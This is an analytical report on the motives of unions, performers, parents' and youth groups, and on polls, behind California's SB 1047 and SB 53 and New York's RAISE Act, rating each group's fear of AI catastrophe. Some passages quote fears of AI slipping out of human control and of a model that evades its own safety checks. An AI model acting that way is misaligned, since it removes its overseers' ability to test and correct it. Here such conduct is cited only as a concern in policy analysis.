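| Iron Workers (California district council) | Registered support by spring 2024 | Registered support | Did not sign |
| SEIU California | Registered support by June 2024 | Registered support | Signed |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | On the sponsors' list after the veto | Registered support | Signed |
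| UFCW | On the sponsors' list after the veto | Not on the September 2025 list | Signed (Western States Council) |
| SAG-AFTRA | Wrote to Newsom in September 2024 | Not on the September 2025 list | Did not sign |

More than a dozen other unions signed the SB 7 letter but did not register support for SB 53. They include the state's nurses' and firefighters' unions, whose members would be among the first to deal with a biological attack. The unions may have left SB 53 to the state federation, although they didn't do that with SB 7.

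The federation returned to the subject after the veto. In February 2026 its president, Lorena Gonzalez, and other union leaders warned Newsom that failing to protect workers from AI could hurt his presidential ambitions, according to *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence*. The federation's new bills covered workplace surveillance, layoffs and, again, firing by algorithm. Later that year Gonzalez told CBS News that "no non-humans should be able to fire you or discipline you".

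National unions had similar priorities. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have stopped states from passing laws like SB 53 as well as laws like SB 7. Unions objected in a letter to senators, and the Transportation Trades Department, a group of transport unions, quotes the harms they listed: surveillance of workers, firing by algorithm, manipulation of prices and wages, deepfakes, and "dangerous experimentation with AI-enabled automation systems". The last item could cover a fatal crash by a self-driving truck, but nothing on the list is a catastrophe in the level 1 sense.

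Unions also use "AI safety" in their own way. In 2026 the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, wrote that the Californian federation had launched its most ambitious AI agenda yet, to make officials deliver "the AI safety measures their constituents strongly support". That agenda is mostly about work, so the phrase must cover protection from employers as well as from dangerous models. Anyone counting unions as supporters of "AI safety" could easily miss this broader meaning.

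Both kinds of bill deal with machines acting when a person should have decided what to do. SB 53 covers serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and in their SB 7 letter the unions complain of "management by machine with no human oversight". But an employer chooses the software that fires a driver and can switch it off, so the unions' complaint is about employers and has little to do with AI that nobody can stop.

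The frontier bills were probably a side issue for the Californian unions, which backed them mainly out of solidarity with allies or distrust of technology companies. This is an inference from where the unions put their effort, and it could be wrong about individuals. A union exists to protect people at work, so it would put SB 7 first even if its president was very worried about biological weapons. But a union leader who thought humanity was likely to die out would have had good reason to say so, and none of these statements contains any hint of that belief.

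### Wayne Spence on the RAISE Act

In New York, one union leader, Wayne Spence, warned of catastrophe. He is president of the Public Employees Federation, which represents professional and technical state employees. In a November 2025 article with Alex Bores, he gave the level 1 warning about dangerous viruses.

Bores and Spence connect the bill to the union through public service. They write that the basic job of any public employee is to keep people protected and healthy, and that a possible catastrophe "undermines that duty". This connection is plausible because Spence's members include nurses and other health workers. Bores and Spence don't mention layoffs, surveillance or automated firing, and they list helping government employees to complete tasks as one of AI's benefits.

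Spence put his name to a specific warning, which none of the four Californian unions is known to have done. The warning may have been Bores's idea, though, and an article about job losses would have been a strange way to promote a bill that does nothing to prevent them.

The New York State AFL-CIO posted the article on its website. That suggests approval, but the federation doesn't seem to have published its own memo on the bill, and sharing an article by a fellow union leader is an ordinary courtesy.

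### SAG-AFTRA's letter

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, explained why it wanted SB 1047. It had about 160,000 members in 2024. Its 2023 strike lasted 118 days, and AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending it. The settlement requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica of them, and to pay for using it.

The union was following 18 other state and federal AI bills in 2024, most of them about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill it had backed that was not directly related to its industry, according to Lovely (2024), in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*.

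Lovely had obtained the union's letter to Newsom two weeks earlier and published it in The Verge. The union wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", and cited its members' experiences of pornographic deepfakes made without their consent and the theft of their likenesses. It also described the disasters that SB 1047 would make developers test for and guard against, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It called the bill a "measured first step" towards protecting its members and the public.

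This puts the letter at level 1, but only weakly, because the union was describing the bill's purpose and didn't say how likely such an attack was. Performers whose faces are copied without permission may learn that AI companies release powerful tools before anyone has worked out how to prevent their abuse, which is a fair reason to want safety testing, but they learn nothing about biological weapons. The argument therefore depends more on distrust of the companies than on any view of what future models will be able to do.

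Actors' language can also mislead. Lovely writes that many actors see generative AI as an "existential threat", but he means a threat to their livelihoods. A search for the word "existential" in statements about AI would therefore find many people who were worried about their income.

The timing makes it less likely that the union backed SB 1047 as a bargaining chip to get the laws it really wanted. In the last week of August 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, the union was celebrating the passage of another bill, AB 2602, as the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) reported. SAG-AFTRA announced that Newsom went to its headquarters on 17 September to sign AB 2602, which requires performers' informed consent for digital replicas, and AB 1836, which protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. A week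 later, when the union already had these two laws that directly helped its members, many of its leaders publicly asked for SB 1047 as well.

### The artists' letter

On 24 September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other people in entertainment published an open letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) also names Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and Ava DuVernay among the signers. Fran Drescher, SAG-AFTRA's president, signed, as did the union's chief negotiator, its secretary-treasurer and 12 members of its national board. When Newsom vetoed the bill five days later, its sponsors counted more than 180 artists as supporters.

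The artists thanked Newsom for the two laws on digital replicas. They wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone. They said they fully believed in AI's "dazzling potential" for good, but that its grave threats were no longer science fiction.

They relied on other people for the details of those threats. They pointed out that many of the industry's own engineers, academics and policymakers took the danger seriously, and cited the statement by AI company employees about biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is a borrowed warning at level 1. It was a sensible way to argue, because few people would have trusted an actor such as Jane Fonda to estimate the risk of a pandemic.

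The artists added a political appeal, reminding Newsom that most of them lived in California and telling him, "We voted for you." Lovely reports that one of them, J.J. Abrams, gave $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and that Hollywood strongly supported Newsom when opponents tried to recall him in 2021.

The claim that the bill wasn't about artists is accurate, since nothing in SB 1047 would have protected an actor's job or likeness. But an actor who resents AI companies might support a bill that regulates them, whatever it says. Adam McKay, a director who signed the letter, complained that "massive for-profit tech companies" were deploying advanced AI with very little government oversight, and asked Newsom not to "cave to Big Tech". He didn't name any catastrophe, and he could have said the same in support of a bill on deepfakes.

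There is some evidence that other signers cared about this bill in particular. A person in contact with the celebrities told Lovely that several of them called SB 1047 the "big one", and that some suspected Newsom of signing the replica laws with great fanfare to distract people from a veto. The person also said that many had read the whole bill and had opinions on specific sections. Lovely didn't name this person, who plainly sympathised with the signers, so the account may be too flattering. If it is right, some performers thought SB 1047 mattered more than laws that protected their own likenesses.

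Lovely seems to have become more convinced of the performers' commitment. In his first report, on 11 September, he wrote that SAG-AFTRA and the two women's groups that had also written to Newsom seemed to see "strategic value" in joining the coalition. After the artists' letter, he thought the union's support was becoming "much more than a marriage of convenience". The number of union leaders who signed the letter supports his view that they were committed to the bill, but it doesn't show which danger they had in mind.

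### From robot uprisings to seat belts

Performers who spoke for themselves didn't agree about the danger. The comedian Adam Conover backed SB 1047 in a video in which he called a lot of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but he thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing "real risks" and doing too little to prevent them. He didn't specify those risks in the passage that Lovely quotes, so his statement is level 0. His support shows that the bill also made sense to people who didn't expect extinction, since he mocked a popular version of that fear while asking Newsom to sign.

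Jason George, an actor in *Grey's Anatomy* and a member of SAG-AFTRA's board, told Lovely that AI didn't frighten him and that he only wanted guardrails on it, which is also level 0. But he compared Geoffrey Hinton to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, as the film *Oppenheimer* portrays him. People don't usually make that comparison about a technology that only threatens jobs. George may have meant that AI could become very dangerous but that rules could keep it safe, which would explain why he wasn't afraid.

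He also described actors as "the canaries in the coal mine", because they had found out early how much AI would change. The comparison is persuasive about work, since software that can replace an actor may soon be able to replace an accountant. It is much less persuasive about catastrophe, because a copied voice isn't an early sign of a biological attack.

Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, asked Newsom to sign the bill "for humanity and his legacy". The word "humanity" does not show that she feared extinction, since people also use it when they raise money for a hospital. She named no particular harm and added that guardrails would not stifle innovation, so her statement is level 0 too.

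Sean Astin, who played Sam in *The Lord of the Rings*, sent Newsom his own detailed letter. He argued that California still needed SB 1047 because no other bill tried to regulate the largest language models and the computer clusters behind them. He also mentioned his recent master's degree in public administration, and his argument fits that training. It concerns a gap in the law, and someone could accept it without believing that disaster was near.

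Some performers may not have chosen their own words. On a web page called *Help spread the word!*, the campaign asked creators and influencers to record short videos and offered them talking points, a draft script and feedback. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members posted in support of the bill before the artists' letter appeared, and some may have taken up such an offer, though Conover's line about the robot uprising probably didn't come from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

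Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt went furthest, writing an angry article together for TIME after the veto. Their earlier comments were mild. Ruffalo told the Los Angeles Times that it was only sensible to put "a modicum of oversight" on a new technology, and Gordon-Levitt wanted to "move as fast as we can while being careful not to break anything".

Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt's *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* begins with their own work. They wrote that AI was "currently threatening our livelihoods" and that other industries would be next. But they considered widespread job loss just one of the big problems ahead and thought other risks were "even more alarming". They then told readers not to take their word for it, and quoted the AI company employees and the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. They called it frightening that such opinions were not fringe.

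Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt borrowed this level 3 warning, but they clearly took it seriously. They did not expect catastrophe, though, so they were not doomers in the strict sense. They dismissed villains like the Terminator and Ultron, the robot that Ruffalo's character fights in an Avengers film, as fantasy. They thought the veto would "maybe not" lead directly to catastrophe in the immediate future. They compared SB 1047 to a seat belt, which people wear "just in case" even though most drives end safely.

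Their longest comparison was with PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in non-stick pans and waterproof clothes. By their account, the chemical industry blocked attempts to regulate PFAS by pointing to the chemicals' economic value, and PFAS are now in people's water and bodies. The comparison supports their complaint about lobbyists, who had argued that SB 1047 would stifle innovation. It is less useful for explaining how AI might cause a catastrophe, because PFAS did their damage over decades.

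### The voice actors' letter

Voice actors are especially exposed to AI because a short recording can be enough to copy a voice. On 19 September 2024, Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047 together with a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. In the same letter, they also asked him to sign AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train AI. That bill has obvious appeal for voice actors, whose recordings might be in that data.

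Their main example of harm was a fake campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. They also cited a fall in Americans' trust in AI from 50 to 35 per cent and the technology industry's failure to regulate itself. They wanted transparency and accountability, and praised both bills as compromises. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the letter is level 0.

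Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047. The letter doesn't show which bill the voice actors preferred, but AB 2013 was much more relevant to their work.

### What the actors' union did next

In March 2025 SAG-AFTRA went back to issues closer to its members' work by sponsoring AB 412, a bill to make AI developers list the copyrighted works they had used for training. According to SAG-AFTRA, Joely Fisher, who had appealed to humanity six months earlier, said at the press conference that everything AI generates "originates from a human creative source".

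That October, the union thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, which protects performers from people who copy their likeness without permission. By then Astin was its president (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse' With New Law*). In March 2026 the union was bargaining with the studios for a "Tilly tax" on AI film characters (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*). The tax is named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress.

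SAG-AFTRA's absence from the official list of SB 53's supporters fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence that the union had lost interest in catastrophic risk. The union wasn't on the official lists for SB 1047 either, because it endorsed that bill too late. SB 53 was also a milder bill with less opposition, so its sponsors had less need for film stars' support.

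## What moved youth, parents', women's and community groups?

Parents' groups, women's organisations and young campaigners mostly argued from what had happened with social media. They said lawmakers had let a few companies put a powerful new product in front of children without any rules, and that the damage became clear only years later, when it was very hard to undo. They wanted rules for AI before the same thing happened again. This argument doesn't depend on any view about whether AI could cause human extinction.

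### The lesson of social media

The fullest version of the argument is in a letter supporting SB 53 that 23 organisations sent to Governor Newsom on 24 September 2025 (Encode, 2025). Encode and Design It For Us, a youth coalition that campaigns for safer online platforms, led the signers. The others included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. They wrote that social media had "irreparably damaged the lives of an entire generation of young people", and that policymakers had failed to see it coming.

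The signers thought AI could follow the same path as social media because many of the companies that profit from social media are also racing to build advanced AI and adding it to services that millions of young people already use. They believed that rules like those in SB 53 would have helped if they had existed when social media began. In their view, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research in 2021, could have come forward years earlier without fear of retaliation.

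The letter supports a bill about catastrophic risk but names no catastrophe that AI might cause. It mentions catastrophic risk only in describing what companies would have to publish and what employees could report. The "grave harms" it refers to are those of social media. It is therefore level 0 on the concern scale.

The comparison with social media is persuasive about how companies behave and when to regulate them. If a company knew its product was hurting people and kept quiet, it makes sense to require the makers of the next product to disclose the dangers they know about, whatever those are. This reasoning can lead someone worried about teenagers' mental health to support a bill about biological weapons. But the comparison isn't evidence that AI will help anyone make such a weapon.

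It also fits SB 53 less well than the signers suggested. The bill protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself. An employee with documents showing that a chatbot made teenagers depressed would get little protection, because that harm falls outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

### What the letters on SB 1047 warned of

A year earlier, ParentsTogether Action (2024) had made a similar argument for SB 1047. The group, which says it represents more than three million families, complained that parents were "always playing catch up" on dangers from social media to gun violence. In a letter to Newsom on 17 September 2024, it said that he had a rare chance to get ahead of a threat and that a few companies were building AI that "many experts warn could soon pose large-scale risks to society". The group was repeating other people's warning, in terms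 so vague that it barely reaches level 1. It also liked the bill's plan for public investment in computing.

The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has around 500,000 members, also relied on experts. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote to Newsom that NOW was responding to expert claims about how dangerous AI could be "if it is not developed and deployed responsibly", and that the dangers would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety*. This warning is at about level 1. It isn't obvious why a biological attack or a power cut would hurt women more than men, and the letter makes more sense if Nunes was also thinking of harms that AI already causes. She told The Verge that NOW got involved because it was worried about how unregulated AI could affect women, and NOW had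 previously supported bans on deepfakes made without people's consent.

Nunes's reaction to the veto supports that reading. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, a statement on NOW's website, she wrote that unregulated AI "will continue to have devastating consequences". The word "continue" suggests harm that has already begun. She also described social media as a weapon of hate against women and minorities, and accused Newsom of siding with big technology companies. She named no catastrophe, so the statement is level 0.

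Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California, had a more unusual worry about a race to develop "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be "too late to impose safety guardrails". That is close to level 2, because when people lose the ability to set rules depends on what the AI can do. But Fund Her didn't write that such an AI would turn against people, and it gave no probability.

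Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, also compared AI with social media. She told The Verge that people had seen the harm social media did to children and "how difficult it is to reverse it". It became too late to reverse that harm because the companies had grown powerful and everyone used their products. AI that thinks independently would be a different kind of obstacle, but someone who had watched it become too late with social media might easily believe the same could happen with AI.

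An online petition from the same month, *Governor Newsom: Lead the nation on responsible AI*, made the point about timing without invoking such a machine. It acknowledged that few people know what AI will bring and argued that by the time they do, "it will be too late". This argument for caution under ignorance is level 0.

The Latino Community Foundation also backed SB 1047, but neither The Verge nor the bill's sponsors reported its reasons, so we cannot place it on the scale.

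### The young campaigners

After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action counted more than 100 youth leaders among SB 1047's supporters, but that count doesn't show what any of them feared. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said he didn't want young people to "inherit a world bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way", which is one reason they might care more than most.

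Sneha Revanur, the best-documented of the young campaigners, founded Encode Justice at 15. Her first concern was racial bias. She had read about an algorithm, used in courts across the country, that was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending by black defendants as by white ones. She then helped defeat a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with a similar tool.

By her second year of college she also had much larger fears. In an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Revanur said that AI systems were "slipping out of our control" and that more powerful ones could do "grave existential harms". These fears are at least level 2, and level 3 if by "existential" she meant extinction. She gave no probability and thought that "if we act fast, we can get this right". She also wanted her organisation to keep working on harms that people already faced,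 such as bias.

Her public case for SB 1047 was milder. In September 2024 she and the actor Jason George published an opinion piece, *Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety*. Revanur and George began with social media, whose harms people understood only once "the platforms were entrenched", then cited researchers' warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also noted that OpenAI had rated its newest system a "medium" risk for helping to create weapons of mass destruction, up from "low" for its previous one.

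This is a level 1 warning, and a better argument than the comparison with social media alone. The comparison explains why lawmakers should act early, and OpenAI's rating adds some evidence that this particular danger was growing. Few of the other groups' letters cited similar evidence.

### How much of the wording was their own?

The groups' letters are similar partly because the same people helped organise them. Encode Justice helped coordinate the Hollywood letter for SB 1047, according to The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), and a year later Encode led the children's groups' letter for SB 53. The campaign for SB 1047 also encouraged volunteers to help other people write to Newsom. Its page *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation* suggested drafting a custom letter for someone "based on what you know about them" and asking whether they would send it.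 A sample message in *Join the SB 1047 coalition* argued that the technology industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself, but did not name any catastrophe.

Much of the September 2025 letter on SB 53 repeats almost word for word a letter that the bill's sponsors and allies sent to an Assembly committee on 7 August. The copying left a mistake in the September letter. Near the beginning, it correctly says that companies would report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but further down it says they would report to the Attorney General, as in the August version of the bill.

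In one sentence, the August letter, published by Encode (2025), quoted the experts Newsom had convened on the growing evidence about "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", and described these as the risks that SB 53 aimed to address. This is a borrowed warning at level 2. The September letter omits that sentence and has the passages on social media instead.

Six organisations signed both letters: Encode, Common Sense Media, the Center for Youth and AI, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Oversight California and the Midas Project. They are unlikely to have stopped worrying about loss of control in the seven weeks between the letters. More likely, the organisers chose an argument to suit the many children's groups joining them. The September letter's level 0 is therefore a poor guide to the fears of those six, though it may be a better guide to those of the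 other 17 signatories, which didn't sign the August letter.

Many of these groups had worked on children's online safety for years before anyone asked them about frontier AI, so the shared drafting doesn't mean they took their concern about social media from others. Their views on catastrophe are much harder to infer from a letter that someone else largely wrote.

When the legislature passed SB 53, Common Sense Media gave yet another reason for supporting it. Its head of AI, Bruce Reed, called the bill "a triumph for transparency and trust" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office. He said Americans needed to know AI was safe if the country was to win the AI race, which is a level 0 reason that a company executive could also have given.

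### The New York parents

On 12 December 2025, more than 150 New York parents asked Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act exactly as the legislature had passed it. Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of AI chatbots and social media. In their letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), the parents accused technology companies of knowing about the damage to young people and doing nothing, and described the companies' lobbying against the RAISE Act as the same pattern of evasion.

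Unlike the children's groups in California, the parents also cited catastrophic risks. They wanted companies to test for "extreme risks such as large-scale automated crime" and to report incidents that could cause mass harm. They wrote that the bill would stop a company from releasing a model with a "catastrophic failure mode" until the company had fixed it. Their examples were a model that encourages self-harm in minors, one that helps to produce bioweapons and one that evades its own safety checks.

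This is a level 1 warning in the parents' own name. The last example comes close to level 2, but the parents assumed that the company could fix the problem, so they weren't describing an AI that nobody can stop. They put a child's self-harm and a biological weapon in the same sentence, without treating either as a distraction. A parent whose child has died may well see both as the same kind of failure.

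In the Buffalo News that weekend, students Matthew Steves and Kate Francke made the simpler argument that AI companies should have to answer for their conduct just as students do, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025). That passage is level 0 because it is an argument about fairness that would apply to an AI company even if its models were harmless.

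### Did these groups misread the bills?

Arguably, many of these supporters, most clearly the New York parents, wanted protection from things the bills didn't cover. As passed, the RAISE Act barred releasing a model only if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Helping to make a biological weapon could plainly meet that standard. Encouraging self-harm would meet it only if the law counted harm to many separate children together, and evading safety checks would not be enough by itself.

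The parents also argued that a company confident in its chatbot would welcome testing to show that the chatbot didn't encourage children to hurt themselves. But the tests the bill required were for extreme risks, and a company could have run all of them without learning whether its chatbot did this.

The 2026 replacement for the act drops the ban on dangerous releases that the parents had called crucial. It also counts only deaths and injuries from a single incident, so it presumably would not cover a series of separate suicides.

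SB 1047 was a similarly poor fit for NOW's concerns. In a joint letter to Newsom published by NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, opponents complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Deepfakes are an example of misuse, and the bill would not have covered most of the tools for making them, because a fake nude image of a classmate doesn't require a model that cost $100 million to train. The bill would also have done nothing about a biased algorithm in a courtroom.

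Lawmakers dealt with most of these harms in other bills:

| Harm | Covered by the three frontier bills? | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that encourage self-harm | Only if the harm reached the bills' thresholds | California laws of October 2025 and September 2026; New York law of October 2026 |
| Addictive social media | No | California's warning labels (2025) and its limits on addictive features for under-16s (2026) |
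| Illegal deepfakes | No | Stronger penalties in California (2025) |
| Biased algorithms in court | No | Defeat of the Californian ballot measure that Revanur opposed |

The groups' best reply is that they knew this and also campaigned for those other bills. On 26 September 2025, two days after it signed the SB 53 letter, Common Sense Media (2025) held a press conference to ask Newsom to sign AB 1064, which would have limited children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 56, which requires warning labels on social media. Encode supported AB 1064 too. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* quotes Adam Billen of Encode on Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers whose families blamed chatbots for their suicides. The groups would have had much less reason to fight for AB 1064 if they had thought SB 53 already protected children from chatbots.

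Newsom vetoed Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 and signed her AB 56 (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025). The same day, he signed other laws that require protocols on suicide and self-harm and increase penalties for people who profit from illegal deepfakes (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

Several supporters also said that the frontier bills were only a beginning. Nunes told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Revanur and George wrote that the bill "isn't a panacea for all AI-related risks". Even the New York parents, who expected too much from one part of the RAISE Act, called the act "the beginnings of a path to protection".

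The charge of misreading is fair for one important passage in the New York letter, but not for most of these groups. They wanted the state to start overseeing AI companies and were willing to begin with dangers that weren't their main concern. A critic can still object that a law about biological weapons is an odd first step toward protecting children from chatbots.

Later laws make the idea of a first step look more realistic. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risk to children, show how they tried to remove it and submit to an independent audit. SB 1047 would have required much the same of frontier developers for catastrophic harm. On 28 October, Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen kinds of unsafe behaviour by companion chatbots towards children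 and may let New York shut a chatbot down. The frontier bills may have made such rules easier to pass, but the deaths of teenagers and the lawsuits that followed probably mattered more.

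## Did majorities of the public support the bills, and do they expect catastrophe?

Polls disagreed about whether most California voters supported SB 1047. One that the Center for AI Safety commissioned in May 2024 found 77% in favour. After Newsom vetoed the bill, its sponsors listed "77% of California voters" in the coalition behind it, along with professors, unions and film stars. If the first figure is right, the bill had millions of supporters, too many to have come only from a small movement. But an August poll from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28% in favour.

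### The polls on SB 1047

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a poll for the Center for AI Safety, covered 800 Californians who were likely to vote that November. It described a proposal to make companies test the most powerful new AI systems for safety risks before releasing them. If the tests showed that a system could help to cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards, and the state's attorney general could hold it accountable if it didn't. The survey found that 77 per cent of voters supported the proposal, including 55 per cent who strongly supported it. Support was almost as high among Republicans (73 per cent) as among Democrats (82 per cent).

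In September 2024 Economic Security Project Action, the national affiliate of one of the bill's co-sponsors, paid the polling company YouGov to ask almost the same question nationwide. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports that 78 per cent were in favour, 12 per cent were against and 10 per cent were not sure. These results were within a point of those in California in May. Few voters outside California are likely to have been following the bill, so respondents were probably judging the description in the question.

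YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without offering "not sure" as an answer. Eighty per cent chose "sign it", and Economic Security Project Action put that figure in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). But compared with the previous question, support had risen by only two points and opposition by eight. People without an opinion seem to have mostly opposed the bill when they had to choose.

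The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians repeatedly that summer. AIPI is a think tank that wants more regulation, and its mission includes reducing the risk of extinction, according to its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. In its July question, AIPI told respondents that supporters were worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents thought the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of the state and hurt small developers. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) shows 59 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against. Support was 65 per cent in early August, according to AIPI's *Poll*, and about 70 per cent later that month.

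The Chamber of Commerce's pollster, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 likely voters between AIPI's two August polls. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28 per cent supported the bill, 46 per cent opposed it and 26 per cent were neutral.

| Commissioned by | Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters, California | 77% | Not given |
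| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters, California | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, California | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters, United States | 78% | 12% |

After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support for the bill, which is true of every poll in the table except the Chamber's. It also said that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 64 per cent of tech workers supported it, compared with 59 per cent of all respondents. The margin of error was 5.2 points for the full sample and must have been larger for tech workers alone, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

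### Two descriptions of the same bill

AIPI's early August poll ended four days before the Chamber's began. Both pollsters surveyed Californian voters online, and their figures for support are 37 points apart. Opinion on an obscure bill doesn't move that far in a week, so the questions must account for nearly all of the gap. The Center for AI Safety's poll had the most favourable wording and the Chamber's had the least favourable:

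| | Center for AI Safety's poll | Chamber of Commerce's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | Companies developing the "next generation of most powerful AI systems" | "small startup companies" |
| What the law does | Requires safety tests before release and, if they reveal a danger, "reasonable safeguards" | Creates a "new California state regulatory agency" to determine how companies can develop AI models |
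| Danger it addresses | Disruption of the financial system, a shutdown of the power grid, biological weapons | None mentioned |
| Penalty | Companies could be "held accountable by the Attorney General" | Possibly "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following orders from "state bureaucrats" |
| Cost to California | None mentioned | Companies might leave and take investment and jobs with them |
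| Support | 77% | 28% |

The first wording makes it hard to say no, because anyone who does seems to be saying that a company should be free to release a system after its own tests show that it could help make a biological weapon. Critics of SB 1047 opposed it for other reasons, which the question leaves out. They doubted that the danger was real, that anyone knew how to test for it, or that the rules would leave open-source developers alone.

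The Chamber's wording never mentions safety, so a respondent who had not heard of SB 1047 would not know why anyone had proposed it. The phrase about small startups is misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. The mention of a new agency had some basis, because the bill then included a Frontier Model Division, which Wiener removed three days after the poll ended.

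The Chamber's previous question may also have affected the answers. In it, the Chamber told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, though the state has only about 18 million jobs in total. Respondents then read that SB 1047 might drive the new jobs away.

The worst dangers in these questions are level 1 on the concern scale. None of the questions mentions extinction, or an AI system that people can't stop. So even if we take the 77 per cent at face value, these voters were endorsing protection against weapons and cyberattacks.

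### The question that a critic helped to write

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a critic of SB 1047, wrote survey questions with AIPI. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters in California on 13 and 14 September 2024. The first question listed the bill's main requirements, including audits and a new state board, and then gave both sides' arguments. Opponents thought the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 53 per cent supported it.

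This is the best single estimate of support for SB 1047, because an opponent of the bill had accepted the wording. It is lower than 77 per cent.

Support looked weaker in the later questions. When the poll gave a fuller version of the arguments, 54 per cent agreed more with supporters and 28 per cent with opponents. When it named some of the people and organisations on each side, such as Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48 to 33. In the Center for AI Safety's poll, by contrast, support had risen from 77 to 82 per cent after voters heard more about the bill's main provisions. A long public debate would have included the critics' case, so it would probably have reduced the majority, but nothing in the joint poll suggests it would have reversed it.

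### What voters knew about the bill

None of these pollsters asked people whether they had heard of SB 1047. The Chamber's pollster asked about AI in general, and 87 per cent had heard "a lot" or "some" about it recently, but someone can easily have heard about AI without having heard of the bill.

AIPI's July poll suggests that many people who liked the sound of the bill weren't ready to tell a legislator to pass it. After the first question, which described the bill, 22 per cent were not sure about it. Later, after respondents had read the arguments again, 38 per cent were not sure how their own representatives should vote, while 47 per cent wanted a yes vote and 15 per cent a no vote. When AIPI asked how a representative's support for the bill would affect their own vote, respondents most often said it would make no difference.

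When few people know about a bill, a poll measures how they react to a paragraph describing it. Three pollsters found that most people like the idea of safety tests for powerful AI, and in AIPI's polls, which included objections, a majority still backed the bill. A legislator could reasonably take these results into account, but they are poor evidence that millions of Californians had formed a view on SB 1047. The sponsors overstated the results by counting 77 per cent of voters as part of a coalition.

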